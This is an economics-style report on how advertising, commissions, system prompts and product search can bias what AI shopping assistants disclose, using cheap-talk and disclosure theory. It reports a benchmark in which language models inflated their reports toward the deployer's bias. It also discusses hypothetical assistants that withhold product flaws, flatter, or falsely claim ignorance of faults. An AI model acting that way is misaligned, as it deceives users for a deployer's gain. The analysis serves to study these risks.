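# How deployer incentives shape what an AI assistant discloses to users

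## Who pays for the assistant, and how payment can reach the answer

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary conversation. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. People ask assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT which laptop to buy or which flight to take, and many of them pay nothing for the advice. Somebody else pays, and often gains more from one decision than from another. This report examines how that gain affects which facts the assistant states clearly, states vaguely or leaves out. Economists have long studied the same situation among human advisers as strategic communication, in which one party has information, another has to decide, and their interests differ somewhat.

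### The parties and the money

The user asks the question and makes the decision. The deployer is the company that offers the assistant to users and sets its instructions. Often an outside payer, such as an advertiser or a merchant, also pays the deployer in the hope of a sale. The deployer may or may not have trained the model. Amazon, for example, runs its shopping assistant (Rufus until May 2026, Alexa for Shopping since then) partly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model and partly on its own models.

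In economic terms, the assistant is the sender, acting for its deployer, and the user is the receiver. The bias is the gap between the decision the deployer wants and the decision that is best for the user. Its size depends a good deal on where the deployer's money comes from.

Subscriptions seem to give a deployer the least incentive to bias an answer, because a subscriber pays the same fee whichever laptop the assistant recommends. ChatGPT's Plus and Pro plans work this way, and OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) lists both as ad-free.

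OpenAI shows adverts beside the assistant's answers on its cheaper Free and Go plans, labelled as sponsored and separate from the assistant's text. By August 2026 the adverts were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that advertisers bid for each click or each time an advert is shown. The deployer therefore earns money when the user sees or clicks an advert, whether or not the product is good for that user.

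Other deployers sell promotion inside the answer. In Alexa for Shopping, sponsored products appear within the conversation, and advertisers' existing campaigns are automatically eligible, according to Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026). Amazon also sells "prompts", suggested questions on search and product pages that can open a chat with the assistant about the advertised brand. American advertisers have paid per click for these since March 25, 2026, under the terms in Amazon Ads' *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026).

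A commission ties the payment to the sale. OpenAI tried this with Instant Checkout, a September 2025 feature that let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. Merchants on the shopping platform Shopify were to pay OpenAI 4% of each sale made this way, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales*. The Keyword reported that only about a dozen Shopify merchants had gone live when OpenAI scaled the feature back.

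Some deployers sell their own goods and use an assistant to serve their own customers, so there is no outside payer. Air Canada's customer-service chatbot, for example, once promised a refund policy that did not exist, and the airline eventually had to honour it (Wu, Liu and colleagues, *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, 2026). The mistake cost the airline money, so it is a poor example of an assistant favouring its deployer.

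The last source of income is users' time. A deployer that earns money from attention gains from a longer conversation even when the assistant isn't promoting a product. Meta is the nearest clear example. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) notes that the company uses people's exchanges with its AI features to personalise the adverts they see across its apps. Longer conversations presumably give Meta more to work with, but this does not prove that Meta designs its assistant to prolong them.

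Real companies mix these sources, and a party's role can change. In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored agents that a user can talk to after clicking an advert. A user who clicks moves from an assistant that the advertiser only helps to fund to an agent that speaks for the advertiser.

### Four routes from the payment to the text

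A payment to the deployer does nothing to an answer unless some mechanism carries it there. There are four places where this can happen.

The **system prompt** is a block of standing instructions that the deployer writes and the model receives before the user's first message. A deployer can add a sentence favouring a sponsor in a minute, without retraining the model, even if it rents the model from another company. Wu and colleagues used the system prompt this way in their experiments. They had each model act as a flight-booking assistant, gave it a list of flights, and asked it to prioritise a few airlines whose tickets earned the company a commission. They worded the request as a suggestion, so the model was free to put the cheaper flight first. A traveller using such a service would ordinarily see the recommendation but not the system prompt.

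Payment can reach the answer through training. Developers score a model's answers and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores usually reflect what people prefer or what a checker can confirm. If a developer let clicks, purchases or minutes of conversation affect the score, the model would drift towards answers that raised them, and an inspector would find no instruction to favour anybody. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's answers as optimised for what is most helpful to the user, which would rule this out if that also holds for training. This route is the hardest to see, because a user cannot detect it from one answer and even the deployer may be unable to say which habits came from which reward.

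**Retrieval.** An assistant that recommends products usually searches a catalogue or the web first, then writes about the results. Whoever controls the search decides which products the assistant can draw on. EMARKETER's *A leaked Amazon pitch deck makes the case for Rufus ads* reports that in Amazon's tests of sponsored products in Rufus, Amazon's algorithm chose which relevant products users saw. If a search leaves out the best pair of headphones, the assistant can describe the others honestly and still serve the user badly.

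Instant Checkout is a subtle case of the same thing. OpenAI said that its product results were "organic and unsponsored" and that the merchant's fee had no effect on them. But Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025) reports that once a user had settled on a product, ChatGPT chose which shops to show partly by whether they had Instant Checkout enabled, along with price, quality and availability. Shops that had it enabled paid OpenAI a fee. Easy checkout is also convenient for the buyer, so this factor may have been used for the buyer's benefit or for OpenAI's, and nothing on the screen would help the buyer tell which. Users can see the products that the search returned, and sometimes the sources, but not the ones it passed over.

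**Material added after the answer is written.** ChatGPT's adverts are added this way. A system separate from the one that writes replies turns the conversation into search queries, and a language model selects candidate adverts. An auction then determines which one appears and its price. The winning advert appears below the reply with a neutral introduction written by another model, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Google similarly uses the text of an AI-generated search summary to help pick the adverts that go with it, according to Ji and colleagues. In both designs, information flows from the answer to the advert without changing the answer.

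This is the only route users can see for themselves, provided the deployer labels the added material. But that material may be less separate from the answer than it looks. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI personal shopper is sharing ads with its advice* reported that Amazon told advertisers their adverts might appear in Rufus, and that Rufus might write accompanying text based on the conversation. The advertiser pays for the placement and the assistant writes the text, and readers have no obvious way to tell the sales copy from the advice.

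OpenAI says adverts "do not influence the core organic model", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Taken at face value, this claim covers both training and the writing of the reply. A user cannot confirm it from a single reply, because an answer influenced by adverts can be word for word the same as one that was not.

### Disclosure of facts, disclosure of interest, and lying

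"Disclosure" by an AI assistant can mean two things. Disclosure of facts means telling the user what bears on the decision, such as the price, the flaws and the alternatives. Disclosure of interest means telling the user that the deployer gains from a particular choice. Suppose an assistant recommends a blender whose maker pays the deployer a commission. The motor tends to burn out, and a similar blender costs half as much. The assistant discloses facts if it mentions the motor or the cheaper blender, and it discloses an interest if it mentions the commission.

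An assistant can disclose a commission while withholding facts about the product, or do the reverse. It might label the blender "sponsored" without mentioning its unreliable motor, or describe the motor and the cheaper rival in full without mentioning the commission. Both omissions differ from lying. The assistant lies if it says the motor is reliable, but it can leave out the motor, the rival and the commission without saying anything false.

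Wu and colleagues draw similar lines using the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation. One rule forbids saying what you believe to be false, and another requires giving as much information as the hearer needs. A false claim about a sponsored flight breaks the first rule, and concealing a price or not mentioning a sponsorship breaks the second. Wu and colleagues therefore test for these behaviours separately, and treat conflicts over a hidden flaw and over a hidden sponsorship as different scenarios.

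An assistant can also be vague, which falls between stating a fact in full and omitting it. If a product costs a little more than its rivals, describing it as "competitively priced" is hard to call a lie, but it gives the user much less information than the price would. Flattering descriptions are similar. Wu and colleagues put them in the same scenario as lying because both can bias a choice between two products, but an adjective like "superb" is much harder to prove false than a price.

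The two kinds of disclosure also help the user in different ways. A user who learns about the motor knows more about the blender, while one who learns about the commission can better judge how much weight to give the recommendation. Probability theory makes this difference precise.

### What a recommendation does to a belief

Before the assistant speaks, the user gives some probability to the claim that a product will suit. This is the prior. The probability after hearing the assistant is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them:

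P(suits | recommended) = P(recommended | suits) × P(suits) ÷ P(recommended)

The vertical bar means "given that". P(recommended) is the overall chance of hearing a recommendation, whether or not the product is suitable.

Suppose a product suits 300 of 1,000 users, so the prior is 0.3. If the assistant recommends it to 90% of the users it suits and 20% of the others, then 270 of the 300 and 140 of the other 700 get a recommendation, or 410 users in total. For those users, the posterior probability that the product suits them is 270 ÷ 410, or about 0.66. Users can also learn from not getting a recommendation, because the product suits only 30 of the 590 who don't get one, so their posterior falls to about 0.05.

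The result depends heavily on the 20%, the share of unsuited users who get a recommendation anyway. If that share were 60%, the same recommendation would imply a probability of only 270 ÷ 690, or about 0.39, that the product suits the user. A user who learns of a commission has reason to suspect that the share is higher than it seemed, and should give the advice less weight. A user who takes the recommendation at face value in effect assumes that the share is zero and concludes that the product is certain to suit them.

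### The example used throughout

The theory in the coming sections uses one small example, in which the prior probability that a product suits a user is always 0.3. The assistant knows whether the product suits the user, but the user does not. After the price is subtracted, buying it is worth +1 to the user if it suits and −1 if it does not. The deployer earns 1 on every sale, whether or not the product suits the user.

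| | Product suits (probability 0.3) | Product does not suit (probability 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| User buys | User +1, deployer +1 | User −1, deployer +1 |
| User does not buy | User 0, deployer 0 | User 0, deployer 0 |

A user whose posterior is *p* expects to gain *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1 from buying. This is negative when *p* is below 0.5, so the user buys only if *p* is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the user is indifferent, and the example assumes a purchase.

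Without advice, the user's belief stays at 0.3. Buying would lose the user 0.4 on average, so nobody buys, and the user and deployer both get nothing.

If the assistant is fully honest and tells each user whether the product suits them, the posterior becomes 1 for 30% of users, who buy, and 0 for the other 70%, who do not. The user and the deployer each gain 0.3 on average (0.3 × 1). Both prefer this honest benchmark to silence, so a deployer that cares only about profit might still want an assistant that people can believe.

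The bias comes from the other 70% of users, who are better off not buying even though the deployer wants them to. If one of them buys, the deployer gains 1 and the user loses 1, so the sale only transfers value from the user to the deployer. The example leaves out returns, complaints and lost customers, any of which would make such a sale worth less than 1 to the deployer.

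## Cheap talk: what an interested adviser can credibly say

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it, it binds nobody, and the listener cannot check it on hearing it. Much of an assistant's advice about whether a product suits someone is cheap talk. A user can look up a laptop's price but has no quick way to check the claim "this is plenty for what you do". The basic theory also leaves out reputation and repeat business, so in it the assistant faces no penalty for a false claim. Even so, a user who knows about the adviser's interest can sometimes learn something from the advice.

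### A small bias makes advice vague

The standard model comes from Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, and usually goes by the name Crawford-Sobel. In its simplest version there is one unknown number, the state ω (omega), which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Let it stand for how powerful a laptop the user needs, from the most basic (0) to the best on sale (1). The assistant knows ω and sends a message. The user reads it and buys a laptop of power *a*. The payoffs are:

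User: −(*a* − ω)²

Deployer: −(*a* − ω − *b*)²

The user's ideal purchase is ω and the deployer's is ω + *b*, where *b* is the deployer's bias. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the actual purchase and its ideal. With *b* = 0.1, the deployer wants every user to buy a slightly better laptop than they need. The user knows *b* but not ω, and does best by buying the laptop that matches the average of the ω values that could have led to the message.

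Exact honesty fails even when the bias is small. If a user needs 0.5 and believes whatever number the assistant reports, the assistant can report 0.6 and get the purchase the deployer wants. A user who expects this will subtract 0.1, so the assistant does better to report 0.7, the user should then subtract 0.2, and so on. Any language with a separate message for every state has this problem, because the assistant always does better by sending the message for a slightly higher state. A language can last only in equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its own rule for speaking or responding.

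A blunter language can survive. Suppose the assistant has only two messages, "a modest machine will do" for needs below some boundary *t* and "get a powerful one" for needs above it. The user responds by buying the midpoint of the interval, which is *t*/2 after the first message and (1 + *t*)/2 after the second. Small exaggerations are no longer possible, because the assistant can only jump from one message to the other. At the boundary it must be indifferent between them, so the deployer's ideal there, *t* + *b*, has to lie halfway between the two purchases:

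*t* + *b* = ½ × [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2], which gives *t* = ½ − 2*b*

With *b* = 0.1 the boundary is 0.3, and users buy either 0.15 or 0.65. If a user needs 0.2, the deployer would like them to buy 0.3. The true message leads the user to buy 0.15, which is 0.15 too little for the deployer. The only false message available would lead them to buy 0.65, which is 0.35 too much, so the assistant tells the truth.

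With more messages, the same condition holds at every boundary, and it makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If the first of *N* intervals has length ℓ, the lengths add up to *N*ℓ + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, *N* intervals are possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

For *b* = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 with two intervals and 1.2 with three, so at most two intervals are possible. For *b* = 0.05, it is 0.6 with three and 1.2 with four, so the maximum is three. When *b* is 0.25 or more, even two intervals are not possible.

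| Bias *b* | Most intervals possible | Boundaries | User's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | None needed (exact report) | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.083 |

In the last row the assistant conveys nothing, and the user buys 0.5 every time.

The intervals are longest at the top of the scale, the direction in which the deployer wants to push the user. With *b* = 0.1, a recommendation of "modest" narrows the user's need to a range 0.3 wide, while "powerful" leaves a range 0.7 wide. So an adviser that gains when people spend more is most informative when it tells them to spend little.

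Vagueness hurts the deployer as well. At *b* = 0.1 its average loss is about 0.041, against 0.01 if the assistant reported ω exactly and users believed it. The deployer would gain by committing to honesty before learning the facts, but cheap talk doesn't let it. Bayesian persuasion models a sender that can make such a commitment. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that without this ability the model reduces to cheap talk.

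These are upper limits, because there is always another equilibrium in which the assistant's messages carry no information and the user ignores them. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides expect to do best with the largest possible number of intervals. That is a reason to hope for that outcome, but it doesn't guarantee it. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that interval equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

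### When the deployer wants the sale whatever the facts

The deployer in the laptop example does not want someone with very basic needs to buy the best machine in the shop. But a deployer that earns a fixed commission on a single product gains from every sale, whatever the user needs. This is the case in the running example, where the deployer earns 1 per sale and the product suits 30% of users.

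If users bought whenever the assistant said "buy", the assistant would say it to everyone, including the 70% whom the product does not suit. The recommendation would then be equally likely whether or not the product suits the user, so by Bayes' rule the posterior would equal the prior of 0.3, below the 0.5 a user needs to buy. Rational users therefore ignore the recommendation and nobody buys, so both sides get 0 instead of the 0.3 each they would get if the assistant were honest.

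Cleverer wording does not help the deployer. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) studies senders who care only about what the receiver does, not about the facts. In equilibrium, every message such a sender uses must earn it the same payoff, since otherwise it would switch to the most profitable one. Users' posteriors must average to the prior of 0.3, so at least one message must leave them at 0.3 or below, where they don't buy and the deployer earns nothing. Every other message must therefore earn nothing too.

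An adviser with a stake in the sale can still make credible comparisons between products. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, gives the example of a seller who knows the quality of two products and earns the same from selling either. Each product's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and so is the value of the buyer's outside alternative, which only the buyer knows. If the seller says nothing, the buyer expects a quality of 1/2 from each product and buys half the time. If the seller names the better one, the buyer expects a quality of 2/3 from it and buys two-thirds of the time, which leaves both better off. The seller has no reason to name the wrong product, because praising one lowers the buyer's opinion of the other and the seller earns the same from both.

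The seller cannot credibly add that the better product is good, because it would want to say so every time. Lipnowski and Ravid found that in a symmetric case like this one, with any number of products, a seller relying on cheap talk can do no better than name its best product. If a shop earned the same margin on every laptop, users could therefore trust its assistant's ranking of the laptops but not its claims about how good they are.

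Unequal commissions make an adviser's ranking of products less honest. *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, by Chung and Harbaugh, analyses a game in which one of two products is good, the other is worthless, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The customer can also buy neither. In equilibrium, the commission on each product times the chance that the customer accepts a recommendation for it must be the same for both products. If product A pays a higher commission than B, customers must therefore accept recommendations for A less often, and they will do so only if some of those recommendations are false.

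Suppose the seller earns 1.5 from selling A and 1 from selling B, and a good product is worth 1 to the customer, while outside alternatives are worth at most 1. The seller recommends A whenever A is better, and also in half the cases where B is better. A recommendation for A is right two times in three, and customers accept it two times in three, so it earns the seller an average of 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. A recommendation for B is always right and always accepted, so it also earns 1. If A paid twice as much as B, the seller would recommend A every time, and the customer would learn nothing from the recommendation. In the flight-booking experiments by Wu and colleagues, only a few airlines paid the company a commission, so a purely self-interested assistant would have had no reason to recommend the others.

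A seller who earns unequal commissions can sometimes still give buyers useful information. Chakraborty and Harbaugh proved that when quality varies continuously over two or more dimensions, the seller can credibly make some informative comparison, however large the imbalance in commissions, provided the buyer knows what it is. In laboratory tests, Chung and Harbaugh found that people playing the expert lied more when the decision maker was unsure whether they were biased. Experts with no bias between the two products tended to recommend whichever one a biased expert would not, to avoid suspicion. A user who cannot see the commissions therefore cannot tell how much to discount a ranking, or in which direction.

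### Credulous users

The users so far have been rational, so the worst an assistant could do was fail to help them. Credulous users take a recommendation at face value. If every user in the running example is credulous, the assistant tells them all to buy, and they do. They lose 0.4 each on average, the same as if they had bought without advice, while the deployer earns 1 per user. Rational users heard the same recommendation and lost nothing by it, so the harm comes entirely from misplaced trust.

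Real populations presumably include both credulous and skeptical users. If a fraction *c* of users is credulous, an assistant that always says "buy" earns the deployer an average of *c* per user, because the skeptical users ignore it. A completely honest assistant that everybody believed would earn 0.3 per user. So when more than 30% of users are credulous, the deployer makes more money from an assistant that always says "buy" than from a completely honest one, even if it could make that honesty believable. The skeptical users aren't misled, but they lose advice that would have been worth 0.3 to them.

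Credulity does less damage when the bias is small. In the laptop example with *b* = 0.1, an assistant facing a credulous user reports ω + 0.1, and the user buys a laptop 0.1 too powerful. The user loses about 0.01, less than the 0.031 that a rational user loses in the best equilibrium. The credulous user does better because the exaggerated number, though biased, is much more precise than an unbiased message like "get a powerful one". *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) reports a similar pattern when only some receivers are credulous. The sender inflates its language and the resulting actions are biased, but more information gets through than when every receiver is strategic.

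The presence of credulous users can help wary ones learn the truth. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) shows that if the quantity the sender knows about has no upper limit, credulous receivers can give the sender a reason to exaggerate in a way that still reveals the true value. Wary receivers correct for the exaggeration and learn that value, while credulous ones are deceived. The sender can also end up exaggerating in this way if it has something to lose by lying.

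### Language models in the Crawford-Sobel game

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models from 2024 and 2025 as the sender: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. Each prompt gave the model the state to six decimal places, the bias, and the sender's own payoff or aim, and asked for one short message to the receiver. The researchers used five biases (0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12) and three wordings of the task: one neutral, one telling the model to maximise its own payoff, and one stressing accuracy and honesty. They tested 200 states for each combination of model, bias and wording, which produced 12,000 messages.

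They scored the messages by estimating what a receiver could infer from them after learning how each model communicated under each condition. The score runs from 0, when the receiver can infer nothing about the state, to 1, when the receiver can infer it to within a twentieth of the range.

| Bias *b* | Most intervals in theory | Informativeness in theory | Informativeness observed |
|---|---|---|---|
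| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

The models revealed between 1.8 and 4.2 times as much as the most informative equilibrium allows. Informativeness fell as the bias rose, which agrees with the theory, but nearly all the messages contained a number close to ω + *b* rather than a vague interval. At a bias of 0.08, the fitted line was 0.077 + 0.968ω. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, rather than to be honest, changed informativeness by only a few hundredths, and the direction depended on how the researchers decoded the messages.

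Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the models are not exploiting the incentive to mislead, within this narrow task. That seems too generous. A report of 0.58 when the truth is 0.5 is false, and all four models shifted their reports upwards in this way. The shift doesn't show up in the scoring because the receiver learns to subtract it. A credulous user would not subtract it, and would buy exactly what the deployer wanted, so reporting ω + *b* is the best strategy against such a user. The models depart from equilibrium by not exaggerating further once the receiver has learned to discount their reports.

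Less sinister explanations are possible. A model given ω and *b* in a prompt, along with a payoff that peaks at their sum, may simply add them. Llama passed only 1 of 15 checks on whether it understood the game, so its messages may not reflect any view of the receiver. Claude passed all 15 and GPT-4o passed 13, but both also exaggerated. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts.

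### Is the assistant a strategic sender?

Cheap talk theory assumes that the sender picks whichever message benefits it most. A language model doesn't receive the commission its deployer earns, and its developer has probably trained it to be honest, so the theory may not apply to it at all.

The benchmark gives this objection some support. If the models had been weighing payoffs, an instruction to maximise their own should have changed how much they revealed, but it barely did. Training for honesty might work like a built-in penalty for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models senders who face such a penalty. They fall between senders who lie freely and senders who can withhold facts but not misstate them. The penalty changes the outcome of the running example if it exceeds what the assistant gains by saying "buy" to an unsuited user. The assistant then says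 "buy" only when the product suits the user, so users can believe it.

But a reluctance to lie may change only how much a sender lies. Chung and Harbaugh built lying costs into their commission game and found that raising the commission on one product pushed recommendations in the same direction at any level of reluctance. The benchmark results also suggest this, since the models' reports rose almost one for one with the bias.

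Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) argue in *Generative AI as Economic Agents* for treating an assistant as an economic agent, because training leads a model to act as though it had preferences, which may differ from the user's. They add that a deployed model has access only to the conversation, so its implicit preferences can concern how the conversation goes but not what happens to the user afterwards. A model trained to seem helpful might then overemphasize a product's surprising features. They also give an example in which a rational user gains nothing from an assistant that supplies only accurate facts. An assistant with preferences only about the conversation is strategic in a way, but unlike the sender in Crawford-Sobel, it has no preference about what the user buys.

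An assistant would come closer to being that sender if its developer fed purchases back into training. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, simulated this with a very simple learning program, which records how much reward each message has brought in each state and comes to favour the messages that brought the most. Without a bias, the program learned to deliver at least 98% of the benefit of full honesty. With a bias of 0.1 or 0.2, it used one or more fixed, vague messages for the highest states, but its messages for lower states never settled. It kept switching to the message for a slightly higher state, which changed what the messages meant. It learned to exaggerate in this way without being programmed to. Both sides still did better than in the best Crawford-Sobel equilibrium, but only because the simulated receiver always knew what each message currently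 meant. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a receiver who lagged behind would learn less, and someone who asks an assistant about laptops once every few years would lag far behind.

The answer therefore depends on how the sales incentive affects what the assistant says. If purchases shape the training reward, the strategic model is a reasonable first guess about the assistant itself, although the assistant may never reach an equilibrium. If the incentive acts through the system prompt or the product search, the assistant may have no stake in the sale, but the deployer that writes the prompt and controls the search does. An honest assistant limits what the deployer can get it to assert, but it might refuse to call the blender's motor reliable and still follow an instruction to discuss only the colour and the price.

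## Leaving things out: when facts can be checked but need not be mentioned

Whether an assistant misleads the user by not mentioning the blender's unreliable motor depends on what the user infers from the omission. Many facts that matter in a purchase, such as price or battery life, are verifiable information, which the user can check once it is shown. The assistant can withhold such facts but not falsify them. Under these conditions, even a self-interested seller may end up revealing everything.

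### Why silence can give the answer away

Suppose a shop sells a laptop whose battery lasts 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 hours, and users consider each figure equally likely. The shop's assistant knows the true figure and can either state it or say nothing. Users will pay more for a longer battery life.

If the assistant never mentioned the battery, users would expect the average battery life, 8 hours. A shop with a 10-hour or 12-hour laptop would then be underpaid, so its assistant would state the battery life. Once users know this, they take silence to mean 8 hours or less, which gives other shops a reason to disclose theirs too.

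| What silence could mean | Average | Laptops whose shops now gain by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 hours | 8 hours | 10 and 12 hours |
| 4, 6 or 8 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours |
| 4 or 6 hours | 5 hours | 6 hours |
| 4 hours | 4 hours | None |

In the end only the worst laptop's assistant stays silent, and users know exactly what the silence means. Economists call this process unravelling.

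Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used boxes of apples to explain why a seller who cannot lie will disclose everything. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. If the seller says "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Grossman found full disclosure even for a monopolist with no repeat customers, who should be most tempted to conceal. Where the argument holds, a legal duty to disclose adds nothing to a ban on lying.

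The seller in this example may make a vague statement as long as it is true. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) defines a verifiable message as a set of possibilities that includes the true one. If the battery lasts 8 hours, the seller may therefore say "at least 6 hours" but not "at least 10 hours".

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever the salesman withholds, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything relevant. Milgrom requires the buyer to respond sensibly to every possible report, which rules out the equilibrium in which the buyer ignores all reports, as can also happen in cheap talk.

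Both arguments apply only to facts that are easy to state and check. Among Grossman's examples, the weight of a diamond meets this condition, but a claim that a product will "make the buyer happy" does not. Grossman showed that a seller can offer a full warranty when a product's qualities are hard to describe, and that rational buyers would be suspicious of anything less.

### When the assistant may not know

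Unravelling also requires users to know that the assistant has the fact. The running example, with two changes, shows what happens when they are unsure. The product now suits 60% of users instead of 30%, and an assistant that knows whether the product suits a user can prove it, for example by showing that a laptop runs the program the user needs.

At this higher prior, users buy even without advice and gain 0.2 on average (0.6 − 0.4). An assistant that always knew the truth and revealed it would raise their average gain to 0.6 by warning off the 40% who would lose by buying. But it would cut the deployer's earnings from 1 to 0.6 per user.

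Unravelling can fail here even if the assistant always knows whether the product is a good match. If users expect it to announce every good match, they take silence as a warning and don't buy. But if it says nothing to anyone, users learn nothing from its silence and they all buy, so the deployer has no reason to announce the good matches. Both patterns are equilibria. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies the general problem. When a buyer has only a few possible actions, a small improvement in the buyer's belief may not change which one they choose, so the seller can withhold some facts. In the battery example, by contrast, every extra hour raised the price.

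An assistant can more easily leave out a fact when users think it may not know it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not affect the company's future earnings. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes Dye's model as one in which the sender, here the manager, may have no evidence, and a sender who has some can pretend to have none.

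Suppose the assistant knows only 20% of the time whether the product suits the user, and users know this. It tells the user when it knows the product is a good match, and otherwise says nothing about the match.

| | Product suits | Product does not suit |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant knows (20%) | 12% of cases: announces it | 8% of cases: stays silent |
| Assistant does not know (80%) | 48% of cases: silent | 32% of cases: silent |

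The assistant stays silent in 88% of all cases, and in 48% of all cases it is silent and the product suits the user. After silence, the probability that the product suits the user is therefore 0.48 ÷ 0.88, or about 0.55. This is below the prior of 0.6 but still above 0.5, so the user buys. Those purchases include the 8% of cases in which the assistant knew the product was wrong for the user.

If the assistant had revealed those mismatches, users would have gained 0.28 on average instead of 0.2, and the deployer would have earned 0.92 instead of 1. The users are fully rational and know that the deployer wants a sale, and the assistant never says anything false. They would be worse off if they refused to buy whenever the assistant stayed silent, because most of those cases are good matches.

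Possible ignorance no longer excuses the assistant's silence if it knows the answer often enough. If it knew half the time, a user who expected it to announce good matches would put the probability of a good match after silence at 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43, and would not buy. The switch from buying to not buying comes when the assistant knows one time in three. A deployer facing users this wary would therefore earn more from an assistant that knew less about them.

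A deployer can keep relevant information from an assistant by choosing which questions it asks users. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks mainly about an attribute on which the profitable product excels. The user answers truthfully but has no chance to mention another attribute that matters more to them. A separate recommender with no information about sponsorship can then follow the evidence faithfully and still choose the worse product. The paper tests this with synthetic data and makes no claim about the welfare of actual consumers.

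### Why omissions are hard to notice in conversation

Omissions are harder to notice in a paragraph of advice than on a comparison website, where a missing battery life figure leaves a blank in its row. Users rarely have a fixed list of facts that they expect the advice to contain. Milgrom pointed out that full disclosure depends on the buyer being able to verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know", which an assistant's user generally can't do.

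Answers are also short by design. Milgrom analysed a buyer who can take in only some of the available facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a laptop has ten test scores and the assistant quotes the best three, which are 9, 9 and 8. A rational buyer infers that none of the other seven is above 8. But they might all be 7, or one might be 1, and the buyer can't tell. The omission is no longer suspicious in itself, because any answer that quotes three scores leaves out seven.

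Brevity can also be modelled as a cost of disclosure. Suppose that mentioning battery life costs the shop as much as an extra 1.5 hours of it would add to a laptop's price, perhaps because longer answers put some customers off. After that cost, disclosing a 6-hour battery earns the shop the price of a 4.5-hour laptop. If users assume that an unmentioned battery lasts 4 hours, the assistant mentions it. If they assume 5 hours, the assistant stays silent, and users are right on average because silence now covers both 4-hour and 6-hour laptops. Either expectation is therefore self-fulfilling. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds more generally that full disclosure remains possible if its cost never exceeds what the seller gains by not being assumed to have the worst product, but that equilibria with partial disclosure may also exist.

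Dye's model fits well because language models sometimes lack information. The product search may have missed the review that mentions the blender's motor, or the language model may never have seen such a review. A user who reads an answer that doesn't mention the motor can't tell whether the assistant left it out deliberately. *Cleo* (2026), which presents a more transparent shopping chatbot, reports Łajewska and colleagues' finding that people struggle to detect factual errors and biases in conversational answers when details such as sources and the model's confidence are hidden.

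Unlike someone reading a printed advert, a user talking to an assistant can ask questions. If the user asks whether a blender has any known faults, a missing answer is conspicuous, which restores some of the pressure to disclose. But the user has to think of the question, and the assistant can reply that it has no information about faults. If it does have some, that reply is a lie, but one the user would find very hard to expose.

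### How people read silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in the laboratory with a simple sender-receiver game. Senders disclosed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

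In the battery example, suppose users assumed a laptop's battery lasted 7 hours whenever the figure wasn't mentioned. Silence would then help the shop sell both the 4-hour and 6-hour laptops, and users would overestimate the battery life of these laptops by 2 hours on average. A shop that had correctly guessed how trusting its customers were would have no reason to mention either figure.

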